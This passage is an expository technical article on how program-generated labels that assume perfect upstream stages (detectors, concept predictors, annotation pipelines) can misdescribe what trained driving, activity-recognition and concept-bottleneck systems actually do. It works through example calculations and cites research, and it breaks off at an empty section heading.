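# Rule-generated labels that assume ideal upstream outputs, and how they can misstate what a trained system does

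## Layered systems, label rules and what a label can describe

Many AI systems work in stages. One network turns raw input into an intermediate description, a second works from that description, and sometimes a third works from the second's output. Training such a system, explaining its decisions or testing it takes many labelled examples, and people label slowly, so developers often write a program to do the labelling. The program looks up the facts of each example in a simulator, an annotation file or a solver's log, applies a fixed rule to them, and records a decision, sometimes with a reason.

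Such a label usually rests on the assumption that every earlier stage of the system produced correct outputs. But trained networks make mistakes, and a later stage may have learned something other than the rule. In either case, the label describes an ideal version of the system and can misstate what the real one did. The evidence comes from several fields that encountered the problem separately: image classifiers built around human-readable concepts, modular question-answering networks, models trained on the recorded steps of solvers, self-driving research, and tools that translate a network's internal activity into text.

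### A car at a traffic light

In a *layered system*, or hierarchy, each stage works from the output of another. "Layer" here means a whole stage, which may itself be a large network, rather than the usual machine learning meaning of a single row of artificial neurons.

A self-driving car might have three layers. A detector identifies traffic lights and other vehicles in the camera images. A decision layer uses the detector's output to choose whether to stop, slow down or drive on. A planner turns that choice into a path and a speed for the next few seconds. The detector is *upstream* of the decision layer, and the planner is *downstream* of it.

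Suppose the car drives in a simulator. The simulator stores the true state of every light, so a program can read that state and attach the label "stops because the light is red" to the right moment of the drive. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) did much the same in *SimLingo*. They trained a driving model on sentences that answer the question "What should the ego vehicle do next and why?" (the ego vehicle is the car the model controls), and a program composed those sentences from the simulator's saved state.

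The *ideal output*, c\*, is what an upstream layer would produce if it made no mistake. The *actual output*, ĉ, is what the trained layer produces on the same input. The *label rule*, r, is the program that turns intermediate outputs into a label. It gives the *ideal label*, r(c\*), when applied to ideal outputs, and the *recomputed label*, r(ĉ), when applied to actual outputs. *Behaviour*, b, is what the trained system did, expressed in the same categories as the labels.

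A planner produces coordinates and speeds, so its output has to be translated into words. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) does this with a fixed rule. A three-second trajectory counts as stopping if the final speed is below 0.5 metres per second, as slowing down or accelerating if the speed changes by more than 1 metre per second, and as keeping speed otherwise. The paper also distinguishes the decision that a model outputs in words, the trajectory that it plans and the motion that the car carries out. The car replans at every step, so its motion can differ from any single plan, and a reported b is hard to interpret without knowing whether it came from the plan or the motion.

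### The missed light

The car now approaches a red light with a stopped vehicle ahead. The detector finds the vehicle but misses the light, and the car stops. Suppose the label rule checks the light first and considers other vehicles only if no light is red.

| Term | Symbol | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal output | c\* | red light, stopped vehicle ahead |
| Actual output | ĉ | no light, stopped vehicle ahead |
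| Ideal label | r(c\*) | stops because the light is red |
| Recomputed label | r(ĉ) | stops because of the vehicle ahead |
| Behaviour | b | stops because of the vehicle ahead |

The ideal label has the right decision but the wrong reason. A different rule might have done better. Renz and colleagues have a template for a car that stays behind a vehicle slowing for a red light, which would have fitted this car fairly well. The match would have been luck, because their program takes the reason from the rule-based expert driver that collected the data and does not use the trained model's detections.

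In the table, b includes a reason for the stop, which is harder to observe than the stop itself. One way to find the reason is an *intervention*, in which an experimenter changes an intermediate output by hand and observes whether the later layers respond. If the experimenter deletes the vehicle from the detector's output, this car drives on.

Researchers can also intervene on the scene itself. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the objects in recorded driving scenes into three groups. An object is *active* if its absence over the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is *dormant* if it has no such effect now but could have one within half a second, like a pedestrian waiting at a crossing. Any other visible object is a *distractor*, such as a car parked on the shoulder.

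The missed light complicates this test. A perfect driver who had seen both the light and the vehicle would still be stopped behind the vehicle if the light vanished, so on a strict reading the light is not active even for that driver. Removing the light therefore doesn't distinguish the perfect driver from the faulty car, but removing the vehicle does. The perfect driver would then roll up to the stop line and wait, while the faulty car would drive through the red light.

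### The world, the design and the trained system

"Stops because the light is red" can describe the world, the design or the trained system. As a description of the world, it means that the light is red and a car in this position ought to stop, which is true. It is also true of the design, because the engineers intended the decision layer to stop the car whenever the detector reports a red light, but it is false of the trained system on this occasion.

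Philosophers make a related distinction between reasons that favour an action and reasons for which somebody acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but she introduces it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The car's case is roughly similar, since the red light favours stopping but the car stops because of the vehicle ahead. Unlike the minister's motive, the vehicle ahead is also a good reason for the action, so only the label is at fault. The car also need not have motives. The encyclopedia has a further category for reasons that merely explain an action, which is enough to describe the trained system.

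The distinction between the design and the trained system is the easier one to overlook, since engineers can read the design but have to find out what training produced. For example, *neural module networks* answer a question by running a program of small networks, each with an assigned job such as finding an object or checking a relation between two objects. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the modules learn from the end task, so nothing guarantees that the module called "find" learns to find things. If it does not, the program no longer faithfully explains the network, because nobody can reliably predict the intermediate outputs from it.

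*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly distinguishes the objective that an AI system's designers have in mind, the one they use to build the system, and the one that best describes what happens. The last two correspond well to the design and the trained system. The first does not correspond to the world, because it concerns what the designers want, whereas facts about the world, such as whether a light is red, do not depend on what anyone wants.

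An ideal label comes from applying the design's rule to facts about the world, without using any information from the trained system. The label may well be true of the trained system, but someone has to check that it is.

### Two kinds of ground truth

Research on explaining AI models has the same ambiguity over the term "ground truth", the answer that an evaluator treats as correct. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates two notions. Ground truth can mean the features responsible for the correct answer in the process that generated the data, or the features that influence the model's prediction, including spurious ones that the model should have ignored.

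They adopt the second notion and measure it by removal. For a model f, an input x and some part S of that input, the importance of the part is

g = f(x) − f(x ∖ S),

where x ∖ S is the input after the experimenter has taken the part out. Let f be the car's probability of stopping. Taking out the light that the detector missed changes nothing, so its g is zero, while taking out the vehicle makes f collapse. On the first notion of ground truth the red light is a correct answer. On the second it is a wrong one.

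Removing part of natural data cleanly is hard, because whatever fills the gap can itself disturb the model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore use synthetic data, building on an earlier set of artificial bird images in which an experimenter can delete a wing or a beak without leaving a trace.

Evaluators sometimes use the first notion to grade claims about the second. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes studies in which researchers generate data from a function with known weights, train a model on the data, and expect explanations of the model to recover those weights. In the paper's example, a multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) trained on such data had a decision surface that did not match the weights, so an accurate explanation of the network would have scored badly.

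In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) discuss models that scientists use to learn about nature. Reliability, they argue, compares a model's predictions with outcomes in the world, and faithfulness compares an explanation with the model. Even perfect reliability and faithfulness would not show whether the model works the way the world works. They add that a researcher who checks an explanation against outside annotations has already assumed that the model tracks the world.

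The same argument applies to the car. If it stopped at every red light in testing because every test happened to put a vehicle in front of it, its record would be flawless, but each label would be wrong, though only about why it stopped. Oh and Jin concede that tracking is enough for prediction, so someone who only wants to know whether this car will stop under conditions like those of the tests can safely use the ideal label.

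### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes how the system reached its output, even if the output was wrong. People can find an explanation convincing, or *plausible*, even if it is not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned against conflating the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

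A correct explanation is not necessarily faithful either. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's definition, which separates faithfulness from giving a correct argument for the task, because a correct argument exists independently of any model. An ideal label that includes a reason is such an argument. In the missed-light case, the faithful explanation is that the car stopped for the vehicle and did not register the light. An engineer would much prefer this explanation, even though it makes the car look worse.

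Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided "gold" labels to evaluate faithfulness because such labels reflect what people think the model *should* do. They had human annotators in mind, but a person also wrote the label rule, so the objection seems to apply equally. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely the words a model highlights resemble those that people highlighted. A score for agreement with ideal labels is much like that measure.

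In the work on neural module networks, a network is "module-wise faithful" when its modules' outputs match what a person would expect. The explanation being tested is the program itself, read as a claim that each module does its assigned job. Comparing actual outputs with expected ones is a fair test of that claim, so this work is not a counterexample, though the test doesn't show how a module arrived at its outputs.

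The problem matters more for driving models that state their reasons. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) identify two claims in a sentence like "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down". The first is that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre, and the second is that the pedestrian is a cause of it. The usual evaluations test neither claim, because they compare the text with a reference text and the trajectory with a recorded one. If the car in the example had produced the ideal label as its own commentary, it would have scored well on both comparisons.

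Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they rely on proxies. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect strict faithfulness to be unattainable and call for treating it as a matter of degree, so it is sensible to count how often a label fits the system.

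### Where label and system part

The *upstream gap* is the share of cases in which the ideal label and the recomputed label differ. The missed light is one such case, because the decision layer followed the rule but was given a faulty report.

The *rule gap* is the share of cases in which the recomputed label and the behaviour differ. In a variant of the example, the detector reports the red light correctly, but the decision layer has learned to brake for stopped vehicles and ignore lights. The red light is now the reason for stopping in both the ideal and recomputed labels, but it is not why the car stops. A rule gap is easy to see when a model reports a red light and accelerates, a possibility that Renz and colleagues raise, but it is hidden here because the car correctly stops.

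The two cars look identical from the pavement and carry the same false label, but a better detector would fix only the first car.

Whether either fault is visible depends on the label categories. If the labels record only what the car does, as the four speed classes of Zhang and colleagues do, then the ideal label, the recomputed label and the behaviour are all "stop" in both versions, and the case doesn't appear in either gap. The disagreement appears only when the labels include reasons, and someone must then establish the car's reason by intervention to obtain a b to compare them with.

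## How rules turn ideal intermediate outputs into labels

The missed-light example used a rule with two branches. The generators researchers use in practice have more steps, and tracing a single label through a generator is a good way to identify the generator's assumptions.

### A driving commentary, step by step

Renz and colleagues collected SimLingo's training data in CARLA, a driving simulator, using a rule-based expert called PDM-lite to drive. PDM-lite is *privileged*, meaning it reads the true state of the scene from the simulator instead of working it out from camera images. The label program uses parts of that state, saved four times a second.

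The reasons in the labels come mostly from the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula from traffic research that the expert uses. The model identifies a *leading object* and computes a target speed from the distance to it. The leading object is often a vehicle, but it can also be a pedestrian, traffic light, stop sign or construction site. The program builds each commentary from up to four parts.

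| Part of the label | What the program reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Route action | any scripted event under way, and where the car is relative to it | "Follow the route" by default, otherwise a template such as "Go around the construction site" |
| Speed action | current speed, the expert's target speed, the speed limit | one of six phrases, such as "Slow down" or "Remain stopped" |
| Speed reason | the leading object's type, with its state or appearance | a clause such as "because the traffic light is green" |
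| Junction note | positions and directions of vehicles near a junction | one of four sentences, such as "pay attention to the vehicle in the junction" |

Suppose the expert is following a blue van towards a junction where the light is red and another car is crossing. Assembled from the templates, the full label would read roughly as follows:

> Follow the route. Slow down to remain behind the blue van that is slowing down because of a red traffic light. Pay attention to the vehicle in the junction.

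SimLingo has much less information. It receives a front camera image, its own speed, and either the next two GPS target points or a command such as "turn left". It uses these to write a commentary, then produces a path and a speed that depend on that commentary. If the van is tall enough to hide the traffic light, the label still mentions a red light that the image doesn't show. The model may learn to write the sentence anyway, since a van that slows down before a junction often does so for a red light, but it would then be presenting a good guess as an observation.

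Renz and colleagues did adjust the labels to what the camera can see in one case. When the car has passed an obstacle and has to move back into its lane, the program writes a generic sentence about returning to the original route, because the obstacle is often out of view by then. The adjustment covers only that phase of the manoeuvre, so a label can still mention other things the camera cannot see, such as the light behind the van. It also doesn't help with objects that are in the picture but the model fails to recognise, and no program could identify those before the model exists.

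One template depends on what the car does next. If the car is standing in front of an obstacle and stays stopped for the next two seconds, the program writes that the car should wait for a gap in the traffic. The program can look up those two seconds in a recording, but a driver in the moment would have to predict them.

The label is a reasonable answer to what the car *should* do next and why. But Renz and colleagues also call the task "describing the current decision and action", which sounds like a claim about the model, and the program that generates the labels has no access to the model's decisions.

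### Intentions from a designer's chart

SimLingo's labels start from a drive that took place in the simulator, but Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues (2026) had to construct the events as well as the labels for *Neuro-Symbolic Graph Transformers for Hierarchical Intention Recognition from Multimodal Human Activity Sequences*. They wanted to train a network to recognise people's actions and goals but found no dataset with suitable labels, so they started from NTU RGB+D 120, a collection of short laboratory recordings of people performing single actions.

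They kept 58 action classes and designed an *ontology*, a chart of which categories belong under which. It groups the actions under 39 activities, the activities under 28 low-level intentions, and those under 8 high-level intentions. For example, the action "eat meal" falls under the activity EatFood, then the intention LightBreakfast, then MorningRoutine. A program joins 4 to 17 clips of the same performer into an episode, using a table of which actions plausibly follow which, and the ontology supplies the labels for the upper three levels. This produced 11,436 episodes for training, validation and the main test, plus 3,415 for a separate test on unfamiliar combinations.

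The performers in these episodes acted out single actions in a laboratory. They were not carrying out a morning routine, so the label cannot be right or wrong about their wider intentions. It records which intention the designers would attribute to someone who did these actions in this order.

The chart also allows more than one label for the same action. EatFood can lead to MealConsumption instead of MorningRoutine, and WalkAway fits both a friendly departure and the aftermath of a hostile encounter. Soleimani and colleagues tested how far the actions alone determine the labels by feeding the network's predicted actions into a lookup table based on the ontology. For activities, the table scored 87.58 on macro-F1 (a measure out of 100 that gives every class equal weight), slightly above the full network's 86.14. For high-level intentions, the table scored 27.88 and the network 78.41. The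 activity labels therefore nearly restate the action labels. The intention labels seem to depend on how the program composed the whole episode, although a better tie-breaking rule might have narrowed the gap between the table and the network.

The network also trains on 487 logical constraints, which come from the same ontology. One type penalises the network for predicting an activity A without any of the low-level intentions that the ontology permits for it. If V(A) is the set of permitted intentions and p is the probability that the network assigns, the penalty is

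v = max(0, p_A − max p_L), with L ranging over V(A).

If the network gives EatFood a probability of 0.9 and its most probable permitted intention a probability of 0.6, the penalty is 0.3. The penalty is zero when some permitted intention is at least as probable as the activity.

With the constraints at their stronger setting, the share of episodes whose predicted labels formed a valid chain through the ontology rose from 76.40% to 78.79%. Scores at the individual levels changed by at most 0.4 points. Soleimani and colleagues point out that the labels and constraints share a source, so agreement between them is not independent evidence, and they do not present the increase as better reasoning. They also concede that the labels "encode the ontological assumptions of the designers".

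A somewhat more independent check used 22 further rules that neither the episode generator nor the training had used. The ideal labels in the test set broke these rules 9.3% of the time, averaged over rules, and the trained networks broke them 10.8% to 11.1% of the time. The rules rest on the same designers' ontology, so this is not really an outside test. Still, it shows that labels can follow one set of a designer's rules and conflict with another. I would expect the networks to have a similar rate if they learned the labels as they were, including the conflicts.

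### Computer use, labelled level by level

*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies recordings of people and AI agents using computers, with no simulator to supply ideal outputs. Its labelling pipeline, MAP, is itself a layered system that produces labels at four levels, each using the recording together with the labels from the levels below.

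At the lowest level, fixed rules turn raw input into an operation, such as a click. Simple tables determine most of the "functions" at the next level, such as selecting or typing. Key presses need more context, because Shift+H types a capital letter in a text field but jumps to a heading if a screen reader (software that lets blind people use a computer by ear) is running. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then chooses the interface element and the consequence of each action from fixed lists. It also groups actions into methods, such as adding page numbers to a document, and methods into goals.

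The researchers compared the pipeline with manual labels for 30 recordings containing 2,342 actions. Average agreement ranged from 77.3% to 87.3% on the fields that the language model filled from fixed lists. Nobody labelled the functions by hand, and they count as 100% correct "by construction", so the evaluation cannot count a mistake in the rules as an error. For example, MAP treats every pointer movement as navigation, even when a user is only moving the cursor aside to read the text underneath.

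Mistakes at the second level had little effect on the third. The third-level labels were wrong for 37.3% of actions with correct second-level labels and for 36.2% of actions with incorrect ones. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues attribute third-level errors mainly to where the pipeline divides a recording into segments. The language model also receives the recording itself, which probably helps it work around a bad label. SimLingo's label program has no second source and records whichever leading object the saved file contains.

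### What the labels take for granted

Five assumptions recur in these generators, though not every generator makes all of them.

The most obvious assumption is *perfect perception*. The program applies its rule to c\*, so the label fits the trained system only if ĉ agrees with c\* on everything the rule uses. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) examines what goes wrong when a model learns from privileged experts in CARLA. These experts react to road users that are hidden from the learner's sensors. They also receive the exact speeds and accelerations of other vehicles, which lets them succeed with manoeuvres that are dangerous to imitate. *LEAD* studies driving, not written reasons, but a label that takes its reason from such an expert can name a pedestrian the learner could not see.

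Labels also tend to assume *perfect execution*. SimLingo's speed phrase depends on the expert's target speed, so "Come to a stop now" describes the car's motion only if the car then stops. SimLingo's instruction-following data assumes more. A program calculates alternative drives and labels them safe or unsafe, using a simplified model of the car's movement and keeping all other road users on their recorded paths. The program can therefore predict a collision for a lane change that would work because another driver brakes to make room.

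A third assumption is that whatever causes the expert's action also causes the student's. When PDM-lite stops at a red light, it does so because the light lowered its target speed. A network that learns to copy the stop may be responding to something else, like the car that ignored lights and braked for stopped vehicles. The expert and student may also have different plans. Nguyen and colleagues note that a learner often gets only a single target point to steer towards, which doesn't show that the expert is preparing a manoeuvre across several lanes. SimLingo gets two points, which may help but still don't give it the full route.

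Most of the labels also allow only one reason per action. The recorded fields in a repackaged copy of the driving data, Hugging Face's *SimLingo CARLA Dataset (Raw, 4Hz)*, include one type, one identifier and one distance for the object that reduced the car's speed. If a red light and a pedestrian would each have been enough to stop the car, only one of them can fill those fields. The blue van label mentions both a van and a light, but the light is there to explain the van, not as a separate reason. Soleimani and colleagues allow an episode to have several activities and lower-level intentions, but exactly one high-level intention, so their labels can't describe someone who works while eating breakfast as doing both.

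Finally, the labels assume *a correct ontology*, meaning the right categories with the right connections between them. SimLingo makes this assumption too, although it does not call its templates an ontology. Its route sentence changes only for events on a prepared list, so any event the designers did not foresee falls under "Follow the route". MAP has an "Unknown" option for such cases, but 99.2% of the fixed-list fields in its main dataset received a defined label. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues treat this figure as a measure of coverage, separate from whether the pipeline chose the correct label.

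### Why developers use them anyway

Rules are attractive mainly because they save manual labour. Labelling by hand for the MAP evaluation took about 25 minutes per recording, so labelling all 540 recordings in the main dataset would take around 225 hours. Driving data is far larger. SimLingo's 3.1 million samples, at four per second, cover about 215 hours of driving, and writing the commentary by hand would take about 8,600 hours even at ten seconds per sample. Renz and colleagues also generated 28 million question-and-answer pairs for a million frames, more than any annotation team could realistically have written.

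Programs are also consistent, always giving the same label to the same facts. By contrast, two researchers who independently labelled three recordings for MAP had to refine their instructions before they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But a program also repeats its mistakes, so collecting more data does not average them out. To reduce repetitive wording in the question-and-answer data, Renz and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 alternatives for each question and answer. This paraphrasing varies the sentences but does not correct a wrong reason.

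Sometimes there is no practical alternative. Soleimani and colleagues had no comparable human-labelled dataset to use, though they recommend independent annotation as a next step. When labels serve as training data, the system they might misdescribe does not exist yet, so there is no ĉ from which to recompute them and no recorded motion from which to read them.

That last justification does not apply to testing. Renz and colleagues used the same labelling scheme for their validation data, which came from a simulated town excluded from the language training data. The model already exists when it is scored on those labels, so whoever scores it could record its actual outputs alongside the ideal ones.

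### How later models inherit the labels

A label generator can influence models whose developers never ran it. SimLingo is an example, because Renz and colleagues took the rules for their question-and-answer pairs from an earlier project, DriveLM. They released their own data on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The release has 3,308,315 samples, with the commentary in a separate folder.

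In *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a model called LinkVLA. They collected driving data with the same expert, following SimLingo's procedure, and evaluated LinkVLA on SimLingo's commentary and instruction-following tests. LinkVLA also writes a rationale before it acts. One of the paper's illustrations pairs a drive with the sentence "Follow the route, Accelerate because the traffic light is green", which is almost word for word what SimLingo's templates produce.

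LinkVLA is also trained to reconstruct the accompanying text from an image and a trajectory. Wang and colleagues added this task to tie language more closely to action, and the model became better at following instructions. But a trajectory can show only that the car sped up, not why. If the text includes a reason, the model has to get it from the image or from regularities in the labels, neither of which contains the expert's actual calculation. On the commentary test, the complete model scored 57.4 on SPICE, which compares a sentence's content with that of a reference, while the baseline scored 49.2. Because the references are ideal labels, the higher score means that LinkVLA's sentences came closer to what the label program would have produced.

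Information about where labels came from can easily get lost as a dataset is released and repackaged. The official release describes the commentary as "Natural language descriptions of driving decisions" and names the rule-based expert that collected the driving data. The repackaged copy has an optional column described only as "Natural language commentary". A developer who starts from that column would have to read the original paper to learn that a program filled in the reasons from the simulator's saved state.

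## What happens to a label when upstream layers make mistakes

As the missed light showed, a faulty detector can make a label wrong even when the decision layer follows the rule exactly. We cannot infer the upstream gap from the detectors' error rate, even for a very small rule.

### Two detectors and one rule

Take the rule "yield if there is a pedestrian and it is in the lane". One detector decides whether the object ahead is a pedestrian, another decides whether it is in the lane, and each is right 90% of the time.

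If a pedestrian is in the lane, the ideal label is "yield", and the recomputed label matches it only if both detectors are right. If the detectors' errors are independent, both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, so the label changes in 19%. If they always fail together, perhaps because glare blinds the camera they share, the label changes in 10%.

Now suppose the object is a litter bin on the pavement. Both facts are false, so a "yield" requires an error on each. This happens in 1% of cases if the errors are independent and 10% if they are shared.

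A pedestrian on the pavement is an intermediate case. The system yields wrongly if the lane detector errs while the pedestrian detector is right, which happens in 9% of cases when errors are independent. It never happens when errors are fully shared, because whenever the lane detector wrongly places the pedestrian in the lane, the pedestrian detector misses the pedestrian.

| Object ahead | Ideal label | Label changes, independent errors | Label changes, shared errors |
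|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane | yield | 19% | 10% |
| Pedestrian on the pavement | do not yield | 9% | 0% |
| Bin on the pavement | do not yield | 1% | 10% |

The upstream gap for a whole test drive also depends on how often each situation occurs. If 5% of the objects are pedestrians in the lane, 15% are pedestrians on the pavement and the rest are bins on the pavement, the gap is 3.1% with independent errors and 8.5% with shared ones. Yet the system with independent errors fails to yield to almost twice as many pedestrians in the lane, so it makes sense to report the gap separately for each ideal label.

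The upstream gap therefore depends on the rule and the correlation between errors as well as on detector accuracy. An "or" rule reverses the pattern. For example, "stop if the light is red or a vehicle is ahead" still gives "stop" when both facts are true and the detectors miss one.

### Wrong components and wrong rules

The same arithmetic applies when a model's own answers become training labels. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer simple sub-problems, combines the answers with a rule, and trains the model on the result as the answer to a harder problem. The training label is therefore a recomputed label, r(ĉ), and the paper studies how often it is correct.

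They measure three rates on the labels they keep:

- ρ is the share of labels that are wrong.
- ε is the share with at least one wrong component.
- ξ is the share that would be wrong even if every component were right.

A label can differ from the one perfect components would have given only if a component is wrong, so ρ is at most ε + ξ. The last rate, ξ, concerns whether the rule gives the correct answer to the problem, unlike the rule gap, which concerns whether a trained system follows the rule. When ξ is zero, the ideal label is always correct and ρ equals the upstream gap.

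In long addition, a faulty rule can produce a wrong label even when every component is right. The rule splits both numbers into blocks, adds the blocks and joins the results. For 1160 + 2245, it adds 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, then joins them into 33105 instead of 3405, because it doesn't carry the 1 between blocks. With problems of up to 23 digits, 83.5% of the labels were wrong, and 83.3% would have been wrong even with perfect components, so better arithmetic within the blocks would hardly have helped. When Shin and colleagues discarded problems with a carry across a block boundary, the share of wrong labels fell to between 0.1% and 2.4%, depending on the round of training.

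Another of their tasks isolates component errors. The model finds a route through each room of a small maze, and the rule joins the routes with fixed moves along the corridors. These moves always work, so a label is wrong only if the route through some room is wrong, much as both detectors had to be right in the example of the pedestrian in the lane. One weak starting model got 21.4% of its room routes wrong, and 38.1% of its two-room labels were wrong. Independent errors would give 1 − 0.786² = 38.2%. The other six starting models fit the same formula to within half a percentage point. This is expected because a program generates the rooms at random, so the difficulty of one room doesn't predict the difficulty of the next.

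Errors may not be independent elsewhere. Shin and colleagues give the example of ten components that are each right 90% of the time, in a task where any error makes the label wrong. The share of correct labels is 90% if all the errors fall on the same problems, about 35% if the errors are independent, and zero if no two components err on the same problem.

A component can also make an error that doesn't change the label, as can happen when one detector in the earlier example mistakes the bin on the pavement for a pedestrian. Such cases were absent from the mazes and rare when the model wrote short programs (at most 1.6% of labels). They were common in questions that take several steps, such as finding the state where a person died and then when it passed a certain law. With the largest model in the study, 8.9% of labels for two-step questions were right despite a wrong step, compared with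 18.6% for three steps and 36.8% for four. The model sees the original question and the source passages again at the last step, which probably lets it recover from a wrong intermediate answer.

Some of these cases are only differences in wording, because the audit accepted alternative phrasings of the final label but not of the individual steps. On four-step questions, 39.2% of final answers were wrong under strict scoring, but only 29.5% of the same answers were wrong under lenient scoring. Nearly 10 of the 36.8 points therefore seem to come from the scoring, and wording may account for more in the earlier steps. Even so, a correct final label is poor evidence that the steps leading to it were correct, so an explanation based on those steps would sometimes be wrong.

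### Random errors and real ones

In the maze, errors in one room were unrelated to errors in the next. Errors did more harm in recognising human activity. In *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior*, Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues (2026) reused the artificial episodes they had assembled from clips of single actions, this time to predict how an episode would continue.

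Their system receives the first part of an episode, normally half, and predicts up to three further actions, the remaining activities and low-level intentions, and the high-level intention behind the whole episode. An encoder, which they had already trained to recognise actions and intentions, processes the clips. A smaller network, the decoder, makes the predictions.

The decoder also receives the name of each action so far. In the main experiments these are the true names, a setup called an *oracle-label protocol*. Soleimani and colleagues chose it because the strongest competing systems also received true names, and because it separates the decoder's performance from that of the recognition. The main results therefore show how the decoder performs when the upstream layer names every action correctly.

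They then gave the same trained decoder the names that the encoder predicted. Across 24,764 observed actions, 17.87% of the predicted names were wrong. For comparison, they also randomly corrupted the true names at three different rates.

| Action names given to the decoder | High-level intention correct | Next action among the top five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| True names | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| 10% corrupted at random | 75.4% | 78.5% |
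| 20% corrupted at random | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 30% corrupted at random | 71.2% | 71.6% |
| Encoder's predictions, 17.87% wrong | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Random corruption at the closest rate, 20%, lowered the score on the high-level intention by 4.0 points, while the encoder's real errors lowered it by 10.2. Even 30% random corruption lowered it less than the real errors did. The difference was smaller for the next action, where the losses were 7.2 and 10.1 points. On a separate test with unfamiliar combinations of intentions, the losses on the high-level intention were 4.6 and 10.7 points, so the result does not depend on one set of episodes.

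Soleimani and colleagues attribute the difference to clustering. The encoder confuses actions that look alike, and several of its errors can fall in the same episode, whereas random corruption spreads errors evenly. The difference may also arise because the decoder receives the encoder's internal representation of each clip along with the action's name. After random corruption, that representation still indicates the right action and can partly offset the wrong name. When the encoder itself misclassifies the clip, the name and the representation are likely to be wrong together. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

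In either case, a developer who estimated the effect of upstream errors by corrupting ideal outputs at random would have been far too optimistic here, even with a matching error rate. The test has to use the mistakes the upstream layer actually makes.

The team also trained a version of the decoder on mixed input, replacing each true name with the encoder's prediction half the time. When tested on predicted names, this version scored 3.8 points higher than the original on the next action and 1.6 higher on the high-level intention. With true names, it scored 0.4 and 1.4 points lower. The method closed only part of the gap, although the paper concludes that it "essentially closes the deployment gap". The mixed version identified the intention in 68.9% of cases from predicted names, well below the original's 77.5% from true ones. For the next action, it recovered a little over a third of the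 points lost by switching to predicted names.

The system's logical checks detected none of this damage. A filter removes any predicted action that the ontology does not allow under the predicted high-level intention, so the rate of such violations stayed at zero however bad the names were. In one episode, the decoder predicted office work when the correct intention was a morning routine. It then chose actions compatible with office work, so the error did not count as a violation.

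### Should the later layer learn from true or predicted concepts?

Researchers working on image classifiers had already faced the choice between ideal and actual inputs. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a set of human-readable concepts from an image, such as "bone spur" or "black wings", then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which popularised the approach, compared three ways of training such a model. Let g be the part that turns an image x into concepts, and f the part that turns concepts into an answer.

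*Independent* training teaches f from the true concepts, c\*, and teaches g separately. In use, f receives g(x) instead, so it has learned its job as if g made no mistakes. *Sequential* training teaches g first and then teaches f from g's predictions, which lets f adapt to the errors that g tends to make. *Joint* training teaches both at once by minimising

error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts,

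where the number λ sets how much the concepts matter. Here g can adapt too, and may adjust its concepts to make the answer easier to predict, at the risk of *concept leakage*, in which a concept carries information that its name does not suggest.

Koh and colleagues tested all three on knee x-rays, where the model grades arthritis from 10 clinical concepts, and on photographs of 200 bird species, where it uses 112 concepts. The knee figures are root mean square errors, which give the typical size of a mistake on the grading scale.

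| Training | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network, no concept training | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |

Training f on g's actual outputs made surprisingly little difference. Sequential training was no better than independent training on birds, and its small advantage on knees was within the variation between independent training runs. Only joint training clearly helped, and only on birds. It seems that f could not learn to correct much for g's mistakes just from being trained on them.

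The bird results also show how much a rule can reduce the effect of upstream errors. An error rate of 3.4% across 112 concepts means almost four wrong concepts per photograph on average. If f had required every concept to be right and the errors were independent, it would have failed on about 98% of the photographs, but it got 76% of them right. It adds up weighted evidence from all the concepts, so a few errors need not change the answer. The errors probably also cluster in difficult photographs.

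Even the "true" bird concepts came partly from a rule. The original annotations were inconsistent, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. A model that correctly reported an unusual crow's pale wings would therefore be marked wrong, and the upstream gap would include this disagreement even though the error is in the ideal output.

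### Faulty labels for the concepts themselves

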